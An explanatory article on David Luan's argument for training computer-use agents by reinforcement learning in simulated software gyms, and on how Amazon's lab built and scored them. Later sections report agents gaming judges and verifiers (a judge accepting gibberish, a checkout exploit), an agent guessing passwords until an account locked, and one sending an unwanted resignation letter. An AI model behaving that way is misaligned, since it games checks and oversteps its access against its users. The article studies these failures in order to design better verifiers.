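# David Luan on interaction data and simulated training environments for AI agents

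## David Luan's work on agents, and how AI models are trained

David Luan is an AI researcher who co-founded the startup Adept and led Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab in San Francisco from December 2024 to February 2026. He works on agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions and reacting to the results. He argues that a model cannot learn to act reliably on a computer from internet text and has to learn by trial and error. His lab built simulated versions of everyday software, which it called gyms, for models to practise in.

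He explained the approach at length in an August 2025 interview with Alex Heath on The Verge's podcast Decoder, titled *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*.

### From language models to agents

Luan worked on large language models before he turned to agents. He led the research and engineering teams at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, while the company was making the image systems CLIP and DALL-E, as well as GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He then led Google's work on large language models, which produced PaLM. He spent years scaling up training on text, a method he now considers inadequate for agents.

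In 2022 he and several colleagues started Adept. Language models at the time, he told Heath, "were really good at talking but could not take action". Nobody yet sold a product called an "agent", and the founders considered "large action model" before naming their first model Action Transformer. According to an early press account excerpted on cur.at, the product, ACT-1, appeared as a window on top of existing programs such as Google Chrome or Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. Within months it went from answering simple questions to tasks like importing LinkedIn addresses into recruiting software.

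Luan, a co-founder of Adept, says the company effectively invented the computer-use agent, which operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. He grants that good research came earlier. In his farewell post from Amazon, he wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". GeekWire traced the co-founders who had left Amazon before him and found two at Meta and one at Databricks, a data company. Those two companies are far from every major lab, but the count leaves out Adept's other staff.

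In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan, four of his co-founders and other Adept employees, and began licensing the startup's models and datasets, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. Amazon did not buy Adept, which continued with its remaining employees. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, reportedly looked into the deal. Luan said he left to get more computing power. Adept had raised $450 million, but he believed that each remaining research problem on the way to AGI would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Training by trial and error takes a lot of computing power because the model has to make every attempt before it can learn from it.

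### The Amazon lab and Nova Act

Amazon set up the lab that December. Luan and Pieter Abbeel announced it in *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco focused on long-term research bets*, where they described the Adept team as the lab's seed and invited a few dozen more people to join. Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and robotics researcher, had come to Amazon earlier in 2024 through a similar deal with his own startup, Covariant. The two wrote that they wanted agents able to act in both the digital and the physical world, and that they were especially excited about combining large language models with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

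The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and developer toolkit for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Amazon released it as a research preview in March 2025 and as a full service on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in December 2025. Luan told Heath that its typical work was "normcore", meaning low-level office procedures that must be done correctly every time. The travel company Navan used it to automate bookings behind the scenes. Another customer used it for doctor and nurse registrations, and some companies had turned 93-step software-testing routines into a single Nova Act script. The lab's technology also powered Alexa Plus, Amazon's voice assistant. When a user asked for a plumber, the assistant opened a browser on a remote machine and hired one through Thumbtack.

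In the same interview, Luan said the lab was less than a year away from a "GPT for RL agents" moment (RL is reinforcement learning). He meant a jump in ability, comparable to the one large text models had brought, from practice on an enormous number of gyms. About six months later, on 24 February 2026, he announced on LinkedIn that he would leave Amazon at the end of that week "to cook up something new" (Bonifield, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*, 2026). He wrote that AGI was "so close" that he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities, and that he had "a bet for what's next". As far as press coverage shows, he had not named a new company by early December 2026.

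Four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon had left by then. Bryan Silverthorn, who also came from Adept, was still leading research on training agent models, and the lab continued to publish after Luan left.

Amazon cut jobs across its AGI group on 22 July 2026, according to the Reuters story *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (Bensinger, 2026). The company said it was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization". Accounts differ on what happened to Luan's old lab. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the cuts as the end of the lab and Amazon's exit from the race to build the most capable models. Amazon's spokesperson confirmed a narrower change to GeekWire, saying the company was closing the San Francisco site and would continue its frontier model research under Abbeel. Nova Act stayed on sale, and customers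 continued to use it.

Little of the original group can have remained. It had peaked at about 80 people, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. But later events have undercut the larger claim that Amazon had quit the race. Within days, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was dropping most of its existing models to concentrate on a single new one. *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* (李), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gave a similar account, citing unnamed insiders. They described Abbeel's team as the company's top AI research priority and expected its model at Amazon's autumn conference. Nova Act was among the products that would still be maintained. At that conference, in early December, Amazon released Ergo, a model of 1.1 trillion parameters for software engineering and agent work, as *Why Amazon isn't done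 with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reported. Ergo is probably the model the insiders had in mind. An analyst told Herrera that it kept Amazon competitive but did not move it past any rival.

### What each training method learns from

A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to improve the model's output by some measure. The methods Luan contrasts use different measures.

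Most of a language model's training consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training program shows the model the beginning of a document, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and then penalises it according to how unlikely it thought the real one:

penalty = −log p(actual next token, given everything before it)

Suppose a travel site's help page reads "enter your departure city and choose a", and the next word is "date". If the model gives "date" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. If it gives only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and training adjusts the model's weights more. After enough pages, the model can write a decent guide to booking a flight. It has learned this from what people wrote about booking, but it has never pressed a button on a booking form and seen the page change.

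Behavioural cloning, also known as imitation learning, trains a model to copy what people did. For example, someone records employees booking flights and saves each screen with the click or keystroke that followed it. Training works as it does for text, except that the model predicts the recorded action instead of the next word. If an employee opened the calendar when a form had an empty date field, the model learns to do the same. Luan uses the term more broadly to include next-token prediction, since a model that predicts text is copying the people who wrote it. He compares the result to a cargo cult, which imitates the outward form of a thing without understanding how it works.

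In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. For example, it might be asked to book a flight from London to Lisbon on 3 June for under £150. It reads the page, picks an action, sees the result, and picks another, until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. This sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. A verifier then checks whether the attempt succeeded, perhaps by looking in the site's database for a booking with the right city, date and price. Success might earn a reward of 1 and failure 0. Training makes the actions in successful trajectories more likely and those in failed ones less so.

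Suppose this airline's form ignores typed dates without warning and accepts only a click on the calendar. A model that has just been trained on help pages might type the date in 80 of 100 attempts and use the calendar in the other 20. If it gets everything else right, the 20 calendar attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.2. In a simple version of the method, the push on each action is proportional to its attempt's reward minus that average. Calendar clicks therefore get a push of +0.8 and typed dates get −0.2, so the model uses the calendar more often in the next round. It learns this by acting on the form and getting a response, without anyone having described the quirk or demonstrated the way round it.

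In theory, the two procedures are closely related. Cloning raises the probability of the actions the person in the recording took, giving each action equal weight. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the model's own actions by an amount that depends on the outcome.

When training depends only on outcomes, one reward at the end of a 40-step booking doesn't show which step was the mistake, so in the simple version all 40 steps get the same push. A model that fails every time learns nothing, because every reward equals the average and every push is zero. This is a good reason to start with a model that has already been trained on a lot of text and can sometimes complete the task. Luan's lab proposed combining the two, using reinforcement learning on top of a language model. He objects to how much of the training goes to copying rather than practice.

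### Gyms and Luan's definition of AGI

The word "gym" comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning that OpenAI released in 2016, the year before Luan arrived. The tasks were video games and simple robotics problems. In the best-known task, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. At each step, the program receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, then chooses a push. It earns a point for every step the pole stays up. In every task, the program sent an action and the simulator returned a new observation, a reward and a signal for whether the attempt was over, so a researcher could write one learning program and try it on all of them.

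The same exchange can take place on a computer, where the observation is a picture of a web page and the action is a mouse click. Luan told Heath that once models had become clever enough for real tasks, his group asked why gyms should still contain toy tasks instead of the useful things people do on their computers. The group considered naming the project after fitness chains such as Equinox and Barry's Bootcamp, then adopted OpenAI's word, "gym". In this usage, a gym is a simulated website or program in which an agent practises tasks and a verifier scores it. Other researchers usually call this an "RL environment".

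Luan's choice of what to simulate follows from what he means by AGI. He recalled that at OpenAI the term meant a system that could outperform humans at economically valuable work. His own test is a model that can help a person do "anything they want to do on a computer", the first milestone at which he would say the field was basically there. The simulators he listed for Heath accordingly resemble software people use at work, such as customer databases, accounting packages, computer-aided design programs and electronic medical records. Heath mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had lately described AGI as a model that can improve itself. Luan replied that self-improvement interested him as a scientist, but asked, "to what end, right?"

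His test is also easier to pass than many, because a model only has to help with a person's work on a computer and needs no robot body. When Luan wrote in February 2026 that AGI was "so close", he may well have meant only this milestone, though the lines quoted from his post don't make this clear. His example of a true agent, given when Heath asked for one, went beyond computer work. He described an agent connected to a drug-discovery laboratory that would read the literature, run experiments on the lab's machines and use each result to choose the next experiment.

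## Luan's argument that internet text cannot teach a model to act

Luan made the case for gyms in two interviews in 2025. One, Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), came out in February on a podcast run by the investment firm Redpoint. The other was his August conversation with Heath. He did not go through the argument in order in either, but together they give five steps:

1. A model trained on text copies without understanding. It learns which words tend to follow which, but "never learns why the next word is the right answer" (August).
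2. Copying breaks down in unfamiliar situations. A model that meets something unlike its training data does something unpredictable and goes "off the rails" (February).
3. Predicting existing text penalises discovery, because new knowledge is by definition missing from the training documents (February).
4. Useful web text is running out (August).
5. An agent must therefore learn what its own actions cause, and that takes trial and error (August).

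Luan's argument depends mostly on his claims about copying. His claim about discovery follows from how next-token prediction works. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so giving any probability to a true sentence that nobody has written leaves less for the sentences in its training documents, which raises its penalty. Luan said he already held this view in 2020, when people in the field were unsure whether next-token prediction alone would lead to AGI. But the claim matters more for drug discovery than for office work. An agent booking a flight needs to learn how the airline's form handles a typed date, which may be new to the model but isn't new to humanity. The training penalty also doesn't stop the finished model from combining things it has read in ways nobody has written down.

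Luan gave Heath no figure for how much web text is left, but he added that web data is "not useful for training agents." If he is right, the shortage matters little for agents, because even twice as much web text would not help train them.

Luan borrowed a comparison from his friend Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher. Nobody would train an agent to play tennis by having it watch tennis on YouTube 99% of the time and play 1% of the time. Luan wanted something "far more balanced".

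Karpathy made a similar case about a week after the interview came out, in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He wrote that internet text had mattered most in the era of pre-training, the long first stage of next-token prediction. Conversations written by contractors had mattered most after that, and now environments, or gyms, did. He wrote that developers could hope to use environments to do "a lot better than statistical expert imitation". He did not expect the two older kinds of data to go away.

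### Why small errors matter

Luan judges agents by how often they finish a job correctly. He told Unsupervised Learning that if an agent deletes a third of your QuickBooks entries one time in seven, you will never use it again. One of Adept's customers had a workflow that ended with a real truck driving somewhere. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast from his Adept years, he said that at 60% reliability "you're just blowing money". He later gave Heath his own reliability figures, an average of 60% for other companies' agents and 95% or more for some businesses using Nova Act.

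The 93-step software-testing routine he mentioned to Heath shows how demanding 95% is. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole run, the run succeeds with probability p^93.

| Success per step | Errors per step | Success over 93 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 99.45% | about 1 in 180 | 60% |
| 99.945% | about 1 in 1,800 | 95% |
| 99.989% | about 1 in 9,300 | 99% |

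On a task this long, raising the success rate from 60% to 95% requires making a tenth as many errors per step. Luan's stated target for Nova Act was above 99%.

The calculation is only an illustration, since real agents can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent with 99% success per step corrects nine of every ten mistakes, it finishes the routine about 91% of the time instead of 39%. But the calculation can also overestimate success, because it assumes that each step is independent. A model that has only copied people may click the wrong thing and land on a screen that none of them reached. It has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

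Practice could help with this. In a review of 2025 quoted by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained by reinforcement learning on maths and coding puzzles had picked up strategies for going back and forth until they solved a problem. Earlier methods would have struggled to teach these strategies, because nobody knows what the best recovery looks like for a model, which "has to find what works for it".

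How much harm a failure does also depends on whether anyone notices it. In the Latent Space interview, Luan said that when Adept's agent failed, it often detected the failure, stopped, and left the job to a person. An agent that finishes 95% of its jobs and stops on the rest is useful, but one that silently corrupts the other 5% may not be, even though both have the same success rate.

Luan's lab focused on making each step reliable. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes training agents on "atomic behaviors", the simple interactions that make up longer tasks, and compares this to an athlete repeating basic movements.

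### What Luan keeps from text and human examples

Luan considers trial and error alone a dead end for general work. DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, had tried it with models that learned Atari games from a random starting point. He told Unsupervised Learning that a model with no knowledge of the world would take forever to rediscover human language and work out how to file your taxes.

Karpathy ran into the problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before good language models existed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project came far too early. An agent pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward, and unlike today's computer-use agents, it had no language model to start from.

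In 2024 Luan was more enthusiastic about copying humans. He told Latent Space about an old debate with a Berkeley professor who thought that building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had. Luan replied that the field had "a giant shortcut", since it could clone everything humans already know. By August 2025 he was comparing the same process to a cargo cult. His tone had changed a lot, but the method he proposed had changed less. Even in 2024 he wanted to combine expert demonstrations from people with methods that turn computing power into data, such as reinforcement learning.

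In February 2025, Luan still saw two uses for human-labelled data. It could teach a model the basics of a task by example, and it could show the model what good and bad work look like when the task is fuzzy, as in law or medicine. He wanted reinforcement learning to take over everything in between, where companies had been paying for more and more labels to slightly improve models that could already more or less do the job.

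He compared the whole sequence to a textbook, an analogy he again credited to Karpathy. Pre-training corresponds to the explanatory chapters, human demonstrations to the worked examples, and reinforcement learning to the open problems at the end, which may have answers at the back of the book.

### Where the new data would come from

At Adept, Luan expected much of the data to come from customers. When the agent could not do a task a customer needed, the company turned it into a test, and Luan contrasted these tests with "simulator evals". People stepped in when the agent got stuck, which gave Adept examples of what the agent could not yet do. Luan also saw potential in simulation, and told Latent Space that the best part of defining AGI as help with computer work was that "you have an environment".

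By August 2025 simulation had become central to the plan. Luan told Heath that agents needed a great many environments and a great many people carrying out reliable multistep workflows. He thought Amazon had an unusual supply of both. He said almost every kind of work done at a Fortune 500 company had a counterpart in some Amazon team, and gave as examples the medical provider One Medical, the retail side's supply chain and purchasing, and the tools for developers at AWS. Training agents would take a lot of private data and environments, which Amazon already owned.

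Luan was describing what he expected more than what the lab had done. Heath asked whether it was already happening in Amazon's logistics operations. Luan said that his group was close to Abbeel's robotics team and that Amazon was pushing its own staff to adopt agents, so "a lot of those conversations or engagements are happening". GeekWire reported that his departure post listed Amazon.com among Nova Act's users, but a division can use an agent without its work becoming training data.

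Luan himself had described one obstacle in February. He predicted that companies would end up with separate specialised models for policy reasons, because some never want their data mixed with anyone else's. He said that a bank's trading and investment-banking divisions are not allowed to share certain information, and that their models should not share it either, "even remotely through its weights". One Medical's patient records would surely raise the same problem inside Amazon.

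### The comparison with Go

Luan's main example of learning by practice is DeepMind's work on the board game Go in the mid-2010s. The program played a huge number of simulated games against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. It later beat a world champion with moves no human had seen before. Luan told Heath that his lab was doing the same kind of "large-scale self-play" in simulated office software.

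The comparison with Go shows that practice can take a system beyond its human examples. It also fits Luan's view that copying is a good start, since the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate human games. But three features of Go made self-play work, and office software has none of them in the same form.

Go's rules are few and exact, so a simulated board behaves just like a wooden one, and a strategy that wins in simulation also wins in a real game. But a gym modelled on Salesforce only resembles Salesforce, which can change after the gym is finished.

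Every game of Go also has a clear winner. Some office tasks have results that are nearly as clear, such as calculating depreciation, which an agent does either correctly or incorrectly. A reply to an angry customer is harder to score. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gave clear scoring as one of two reasons for the rapid progress in programming. Code either passes its tests or fails them, while writing is "much harder to explicitly judge". His other reason was that programming is worth more to business customers, so the labs give it more attention.

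Finally, in Go self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay at about the right difficulty. An accounting package has no equivalent. In Luan's version, the model proposes its own goals, and something has to keep them hard enough that it learns from them and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

For tasks without a clear winner, Luan proposed using a model as the judge. He told Unsupervised Learning that models have always been better at judging whether they did a good job than at doing it, and that training can exploit the gap. Karpathy is much more sceptical. He described to Patel a training run in which a language model graded another model's maths. The scores suddenly became perfect, but the answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge rated as certainly correct. The developers can teach the judge that this string is wrong,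 but then the model in training finds another that the judge accepts.

Luan's own example of reinforcement learning producing original ideas shows the same danger. He recalled OpenAI agents that finished Flash games by glitching through walls. Though ingenious in a game, the same behavior in a gym would mean passing the check by a route that doesn't exist in the real software. Luan knew this part was unfinished. He told Heath that Amazon would reach the frontier "if" it worked out how to train agents without verifiable rewards before anyone else did.

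### What text already teaches about cause and effect

Luan's claim that a text-trained model never learns why is too strong, and another part of the Heath interview counts against it. He endorsed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which he credited to his former OpenAI colleague Phillip Isola. On this view, models trained on more and more data converge on the same picture of the one reality that produced the data. A model with such a picture has presumably learned something about how the world works. (Models trained on the same web pages might also converge for that reason alone.)

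Others have made the objection directly. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) argued that language models already have some ability to model the world, and that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. He compared human data to the fossil fuels that let civilisation develop far enough to build renewable energy. Karpathy thinks pre-training has two separate effects, filling a model with knowledge and building general problem-solving machinery.

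Cause and effect is also easy to find in ordinary web text. A forum user who complains that a date field didn't accept typing until they clicked the calendar has recorded an action and its consequence. Luan wants agents to realise that "the delete button is probably dangerous", and a model can learn that much by reading.

A narrower version of his claim holds. The web has few such reports about any one company's internal software, and a model cannot learn the results of its own mistakes from it. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described writing a program called nanochat in an unusual style. Coding models kept misinterpreting it, he said, because of their memory of "all the typical ways of doing things on the Internet", so their general knowledge of programming got in the way. This is one programmer's experience, but it is the kind of failure Luan describes.

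### How little each attempt teaches

Even if agents need practice, reinforcement learning may be a poor way to learn from it. Karpathy calls it "terrible" and compares it to "sucking supervision through a straw". In the example he gave Patel, three of a model's 100 attempts at a maths problem succeed, and training reinforces every step in those three, including the wrong turns.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. When only 3 attempts in 100 succeed, the average is about 0.2 bits, and training has to spread that over everything the model did. When a model trains on text, by contrast, it gets a correction at every token.

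Karpathy said the obvious remedy, rewarding good steps along the way, is hard to automate because it is unclear how much credit a half-finished solution deserves, and a model that assigns the credit can be fooled like the maths judge. He doubts that people learn intellectual skills by reinforcement at all. Someone who solves a problem thinks over which parts went well, and he expects AI to need several new methods that resemble this kind of review.

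Yet Karpathy agrees with Luan that AI should learn from its own experience. In the post that Kellogg reproduced, he was "bullish" on environments and "bearish" only on reinforcement learning, whose reward functions he called "super sus". He told Patel that everything before reinforcement learning was "much worse", because earlier methods only imitated people. *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, from the news site The Decoder, likened his position to that of David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers who also want AI to learn this way.

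Luan's plan makes up for the weak signal with volume, since an agent in a simulator can try again as many times as the lab can afford. A little information from each attempt could then be enough, provided the verifier is right about which ones succeeded. In February 2025, Luan named as his milestone a training recipe that would let him give an agent any task, come back some days later and find that it succeeded every time.

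## How Amazon's lab built and scored its simulated environments

In August 2025 Luan told Heath that his lab was turning "every interesding domain of possible knowledge work" into a simulator, including design programs and a version of Salesforce. The model would set itself goals in these simulators and earn a reward for, for example, drawing a machine part correctly.

Luan talked of "a bajillion gyms". Five months later, Amazon's January 2026 post on building reliable agents described gyms in dozens of application domains, with thousands of individual tasks and more on the way. The post also explains how the lab scored an attempt. Most public information about the rest of the method comes from Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, published in April 2026, seven weeks after Luan left.

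### Why agents do not practise on live websites

An agent early in its training clicks more or less at random. The lab warned that on a real site, such an agent might delete data or buy a $5,000 item. Training also compares many attempts at the same task, and the comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same page and data. A simulated airline site can be reset after each booking, whereas a booking on a real site sells a seat and changes the data for the next attempt.

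Real pages also change. If a site moves its calendar, an agent trained on a trajectory that used to succeed will learn the wrong clicks. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of tasks written for real websites, in which 12% of the sampled tasks had stopped working within a year. At that rate, a collection of several thousand tasks would need hundreds of repairs a year, with no alert when a task breaks.

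Many sites also block automated visitors. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes a trial of 70 chores on real websites, where blocking by the sites and changes to their content made the results hard to verify. Training involves far more visits than such a trial. Div Garg, who runs the startup AGI, said that developers want thousands of agents exploring a site at once, and "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked". Amazon also blocks automated visitors, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over a tool that shops on Amazon's site.

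### Replica websites and copyright

To get around the problem, Garg's company, AGI, builds and sells copies of well-known websites for agents to practise on, as do the startups Plato and Matrices. The New York Times described the business in a December 2025 report, which The Star also ran as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*. By then, AGI had raised $10 million and copied Amazon as "Omnizon", Airbnb as "Staynb" and Gmail as "Go Mail".

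It had also copied United Airlines' website, including the name and logo. In the summer of 2025, United's lawyers sent a takedown notice alleging copyright violations. Garg promptly removed the logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". He told the Times that he did not expect further legal trouble now that the names and logos were gone from his replicas.

Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said that training AI on such copies could violate the copyrights of companies like United, though courts might eventually allow it. Removing a logo doesn't resolve that concern, because the copied design is still there. John Qian of Matrices wasn't worried about his own replicas but acknowledged that parts of the law were unsettled.

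New names have a practical use too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for computer-use agents, calls its copy of Gmail "MailHub" and its copy of Salesforce "CloudCRM". Its developers wanted to avoid trademark and phishing complaints, and worried that an agent might close a tab, look for Gmail, and end up on the real site.

A basic replica of a website is cheap by the standards of AI training. In January 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the usual price at about $20,000 per website and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds.

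### What the lab required of a gym

The lab's April post lists five properties that a gym needs, beginning with realism. The page's layout, underlying structure and scripts have to be close enough to the open web for the agent's skills to carry over. Much of this work involves reproducing the awkward behavior of real software. In one drill, a drop-down menu appears to change before the server registers the choice, so the agent must learn to check that the change went through. Another drill uses calendars whose parts move when the page zooms, or redraw in the middle of a click.

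The lab called its next requirement explorability, meaning that the agent can leave the expected route and still find working software. If the irrelevant buttons are dummies, the agent learns one "happy path" and fails as soon as a real site departs from it. This matters for Luan's argument because he wants agents to learn from their mistakes, and an agent can't learn to recover from a wrong turn if the gym doesn't simulate what happens after it.

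A gym also needs plenty of varied data and page layouts. The lab called filling it with records "hydration". In a simulated shop with only a dozen shirts, an agent could memorise where the blue one is. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) finds this weakness in a public test suite built on Garg's replicas. The sites are faithful copies, but each task has a single fixed version, with no systematic changes to the starting data or the look of the page. That is acceptable in a test because it makes scores easier to compare, but in a training gym it would encourage memorising.

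The remaining two properties are a correct verifier and stable infrastructure. Stability matters because if a page times out and the system records a failure, training discourages good clicks. The lab therefore had to decide which failures to retry and which attempts to throw out as invalid.

Mishra (2026), one of the lab's researchers, later described a different way of handling some of these errors in a conference talk, *From RL to IRL*. According to Mishra, the lab passed infrastructure errors on to the agent and expected it to refresh the page, wait, go back or ask the user for help. Real computers also fail, so an agent needs practice at handling such errors.

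### How a verifier scores an attempt

For each task, the lab wrote a specification of the required end state, the database changes that may produce it, and the changes that must never happen. Its worked example was "send an e-mail". The attempt succeeds only if exactly one new e-mail record exists afterwards and the agent has not created, altered or deleted any unrelated record. Applied to some possible attempts, the rule gives these results:

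| What the agent did | Change in the database | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the e-mail once | One new e-mail | 1 |
| Clicked "Send", but the page silently failed | None | 0 |
| Clicked "Send" twice | Two new e-mails | 0 |
| Sent the e-mail and deleted an old one | One new e-mail, one deletion | 0 |
| Sent the e-mail and altered a customer's address | One new e-mail, one altered record | 0 |

A check that only looked for a click on "Send" would pass all five.

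The rule as the lab stated it is incomplete. A message to the wrong person also creates exactly one new record, so a usable specification has to include the recipient and the content. It must also allow harmless side effects. If the mail program automatically updates a list of recent contacts, a verifier that forbids that change will fail every correct attempt. The lab warned about both passing incorrect attempts and failing correct ones, because training reinforces whatever the verifier rewards.

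The wording of the task also matters. The lab considered "Buy a shirt" a poor task because it is so vague that the agent can buy the first shirt it sees. "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" is better because the agent has to search, filter, compare prices across several pages and check the fabric and size before it buys. The verifier can also check the purchase against a definite answer, since the shop's database lists every shirt and its price.

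People make vague requests such as "buy me a shirt", and Luan told Unsupervised Learning that agents should eventually be able to infer what the user meant. Precisely specified tasks give clear rewards, but they give agents little practice at inferring intent.

Even a precise check of the end state can miss bad behaviour along the way. Mishra showed an agent from an early training run that had to submit an expense claim but was signed out. It guessed at the password until the account locked. An end-state check would fail that attempt, but if a guess had been right, the claim would have gone through and the final database would have looked fine. The lab therefore penalised dangerous steps as well as scoring outcomes. In a recording from later in training, the agent asked the user to sign in and then finished the claim. That was one chosen example, and Mishra gave no success rates.

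His other example was an agent that files the expense report but also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter. The rule against unrelated changes would catch this, as long as the verifier checks the mail system as well as the expense system.

### Choosing which tasks to practise

The agent learns nothing from tasks it always or never completes, so the lab built a sampler that tracked recent success rates and favoured tasks with intermediate rates. The April post gives about 30 to 70% as an example of a useful range.

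A short calculation, which is not in the post, shows why the middle is useful. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is p. The variance, which measures how far rewards typically fall from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The variance of the reward is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.21 at either 30% or 70%, and only 0.0475 at 5%. Training pushes each action according to how far its reward is from the average, so an attempt at the 50% task provides about five times as much variance to learn from as an attempt at the 5% task. In a batch of eight attempts at the 5% task, the agent fails all eight about two-thirds of the time, and the batch is wasted because every reward equals the average. At 50%, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time.

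The robotics system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses the same curve explicitly. It chooses its own practice tasks partly by computing 4r(1 − r), where r is its estimated success rate at the skills a task needs. The 4 only rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

The band depends on budget as much as on principle. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Several would accept a task with a success rate of only 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2.5% success rate, 128 attempts have about a 96% chance of including at least one success. A developer who can pay for that many attempts can get some use from hard tasks now, and more as the agent improves.

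### Learning from long attempts

Web tasks can take hundreds of steps, and a single pass-or-fail reward cannot distinguish the good steps from the bad. In April, the lab advised giving partial credit for milestones that the verifier can detect. The scheme in its January post was stricter, giving a reward only when the final state was exactly right.

Karpathy's objection that nobody knows how much credit a half-finished solution deserves is weaker here than in mathematics, because a verifier can check whether a booking agent has put the right flight in the basket. But someone still has to choose the milestones for every task and decide how much credit each earns. The lab also adjusted the training so that a long failed attempt didn't count more than a short one just because it contained more text.

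Another problem comes from using one system to run the agent and collect trajectories, and another to update the model from them. Small rounding differences between the systems can make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same action. The training system then updates a slightly different model from the one that produced the trajectories.

The lab recommended matching the numerical precision of the two systems and correcting what remains with importance sampling, which gives each trajectory a weight:

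weight = probability of the trajectory in the learning system ÷ its probability in the acting system

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so small differences compound. Suppose the learning system calculates every action in a 200-step trajectory to be 1% more likely than the acting system did. The weight is then 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. If every action is 1% less likely instead, the weight is about 0.13, so one trajectory can count more than 50 times as much as another because of rounding. Developers therefore often cap the weights. The lab accepted the trade-off that a cap makes training more stable but the correction inexact.

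### Who sets the goals and judges the results

Luan described a model that set its own goals and judged its own success. The lab's posts describe a more conventional method, in which the success of an attempt is judged against a written specification.

Amazon AGI Lab worked on models that find their own goals. The notes to its podcast, *Tune in*, describe two agents, one that explores the web for tasks at the edge of its abilities and one that learns from those tasks. This covers the goal-setting half of Luan's idea.

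*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method in which a model explores an environment, invents a task, and must also write a function that checks the result. The model then practises the task, and the function scores its attempts. A model still sets the standard of success, but it must do so before practice begins.

Luan trusted models as judges because he thought they were better at recognising good work than at producing it. When the host of Unsupervised Learning asked whether verification mostly meant finding clever methods for each field, Luan replied, "I think you use the model." He conceded that judging legal work or a diagnosis this way is much harder than checking a proof.

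The claim is plausible for office work, because checking a finished invoice is easier than making the 40 clicks that produced it. But training will push the model toward outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly, as happened in the maths run that Karpathy described.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much the quality of the judge matters. The experiments trained models on medical and science questions, and a judge model scored their answers against a list of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The training reward drifted away from the panel's scores under the weaker judge but stayed close to them under the stronger one. Even with the stronger judge, the panel unanimously rejected 15 to 28% of the credit that the judge newly awarded during training, although that share did not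 grow.

Hard-coded checks can be less accurate than model judges. The public test suite built on Garg's replicas includes both kinds of verifier, and *WAREX* (2025) used the suite's model judge because it was more accurate than the coded one. The lab seems to have allowed for both kinds, since Mishra's list of possible verifiers ranges from simple text comparison and database lookups to agents that grade against a set of criteria.

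### Reward gaming

Luan's favourite example of original thinking by machines is the OpenAI agents that glitched through walls in Flash games. He used it to answer critics who doubt that language models can have original ideas, and said humans had never done such things. It is also a standard example of reward gaming. Getting past the wall is a real win in a game, but a similar exploit in a gym can teach an agent something useless. For example, a simulated checkout page might record an order even when the agent has skipped the payment. The verifier would find the order and give a reward, and the agent would learn a trick that fails in any real shop.

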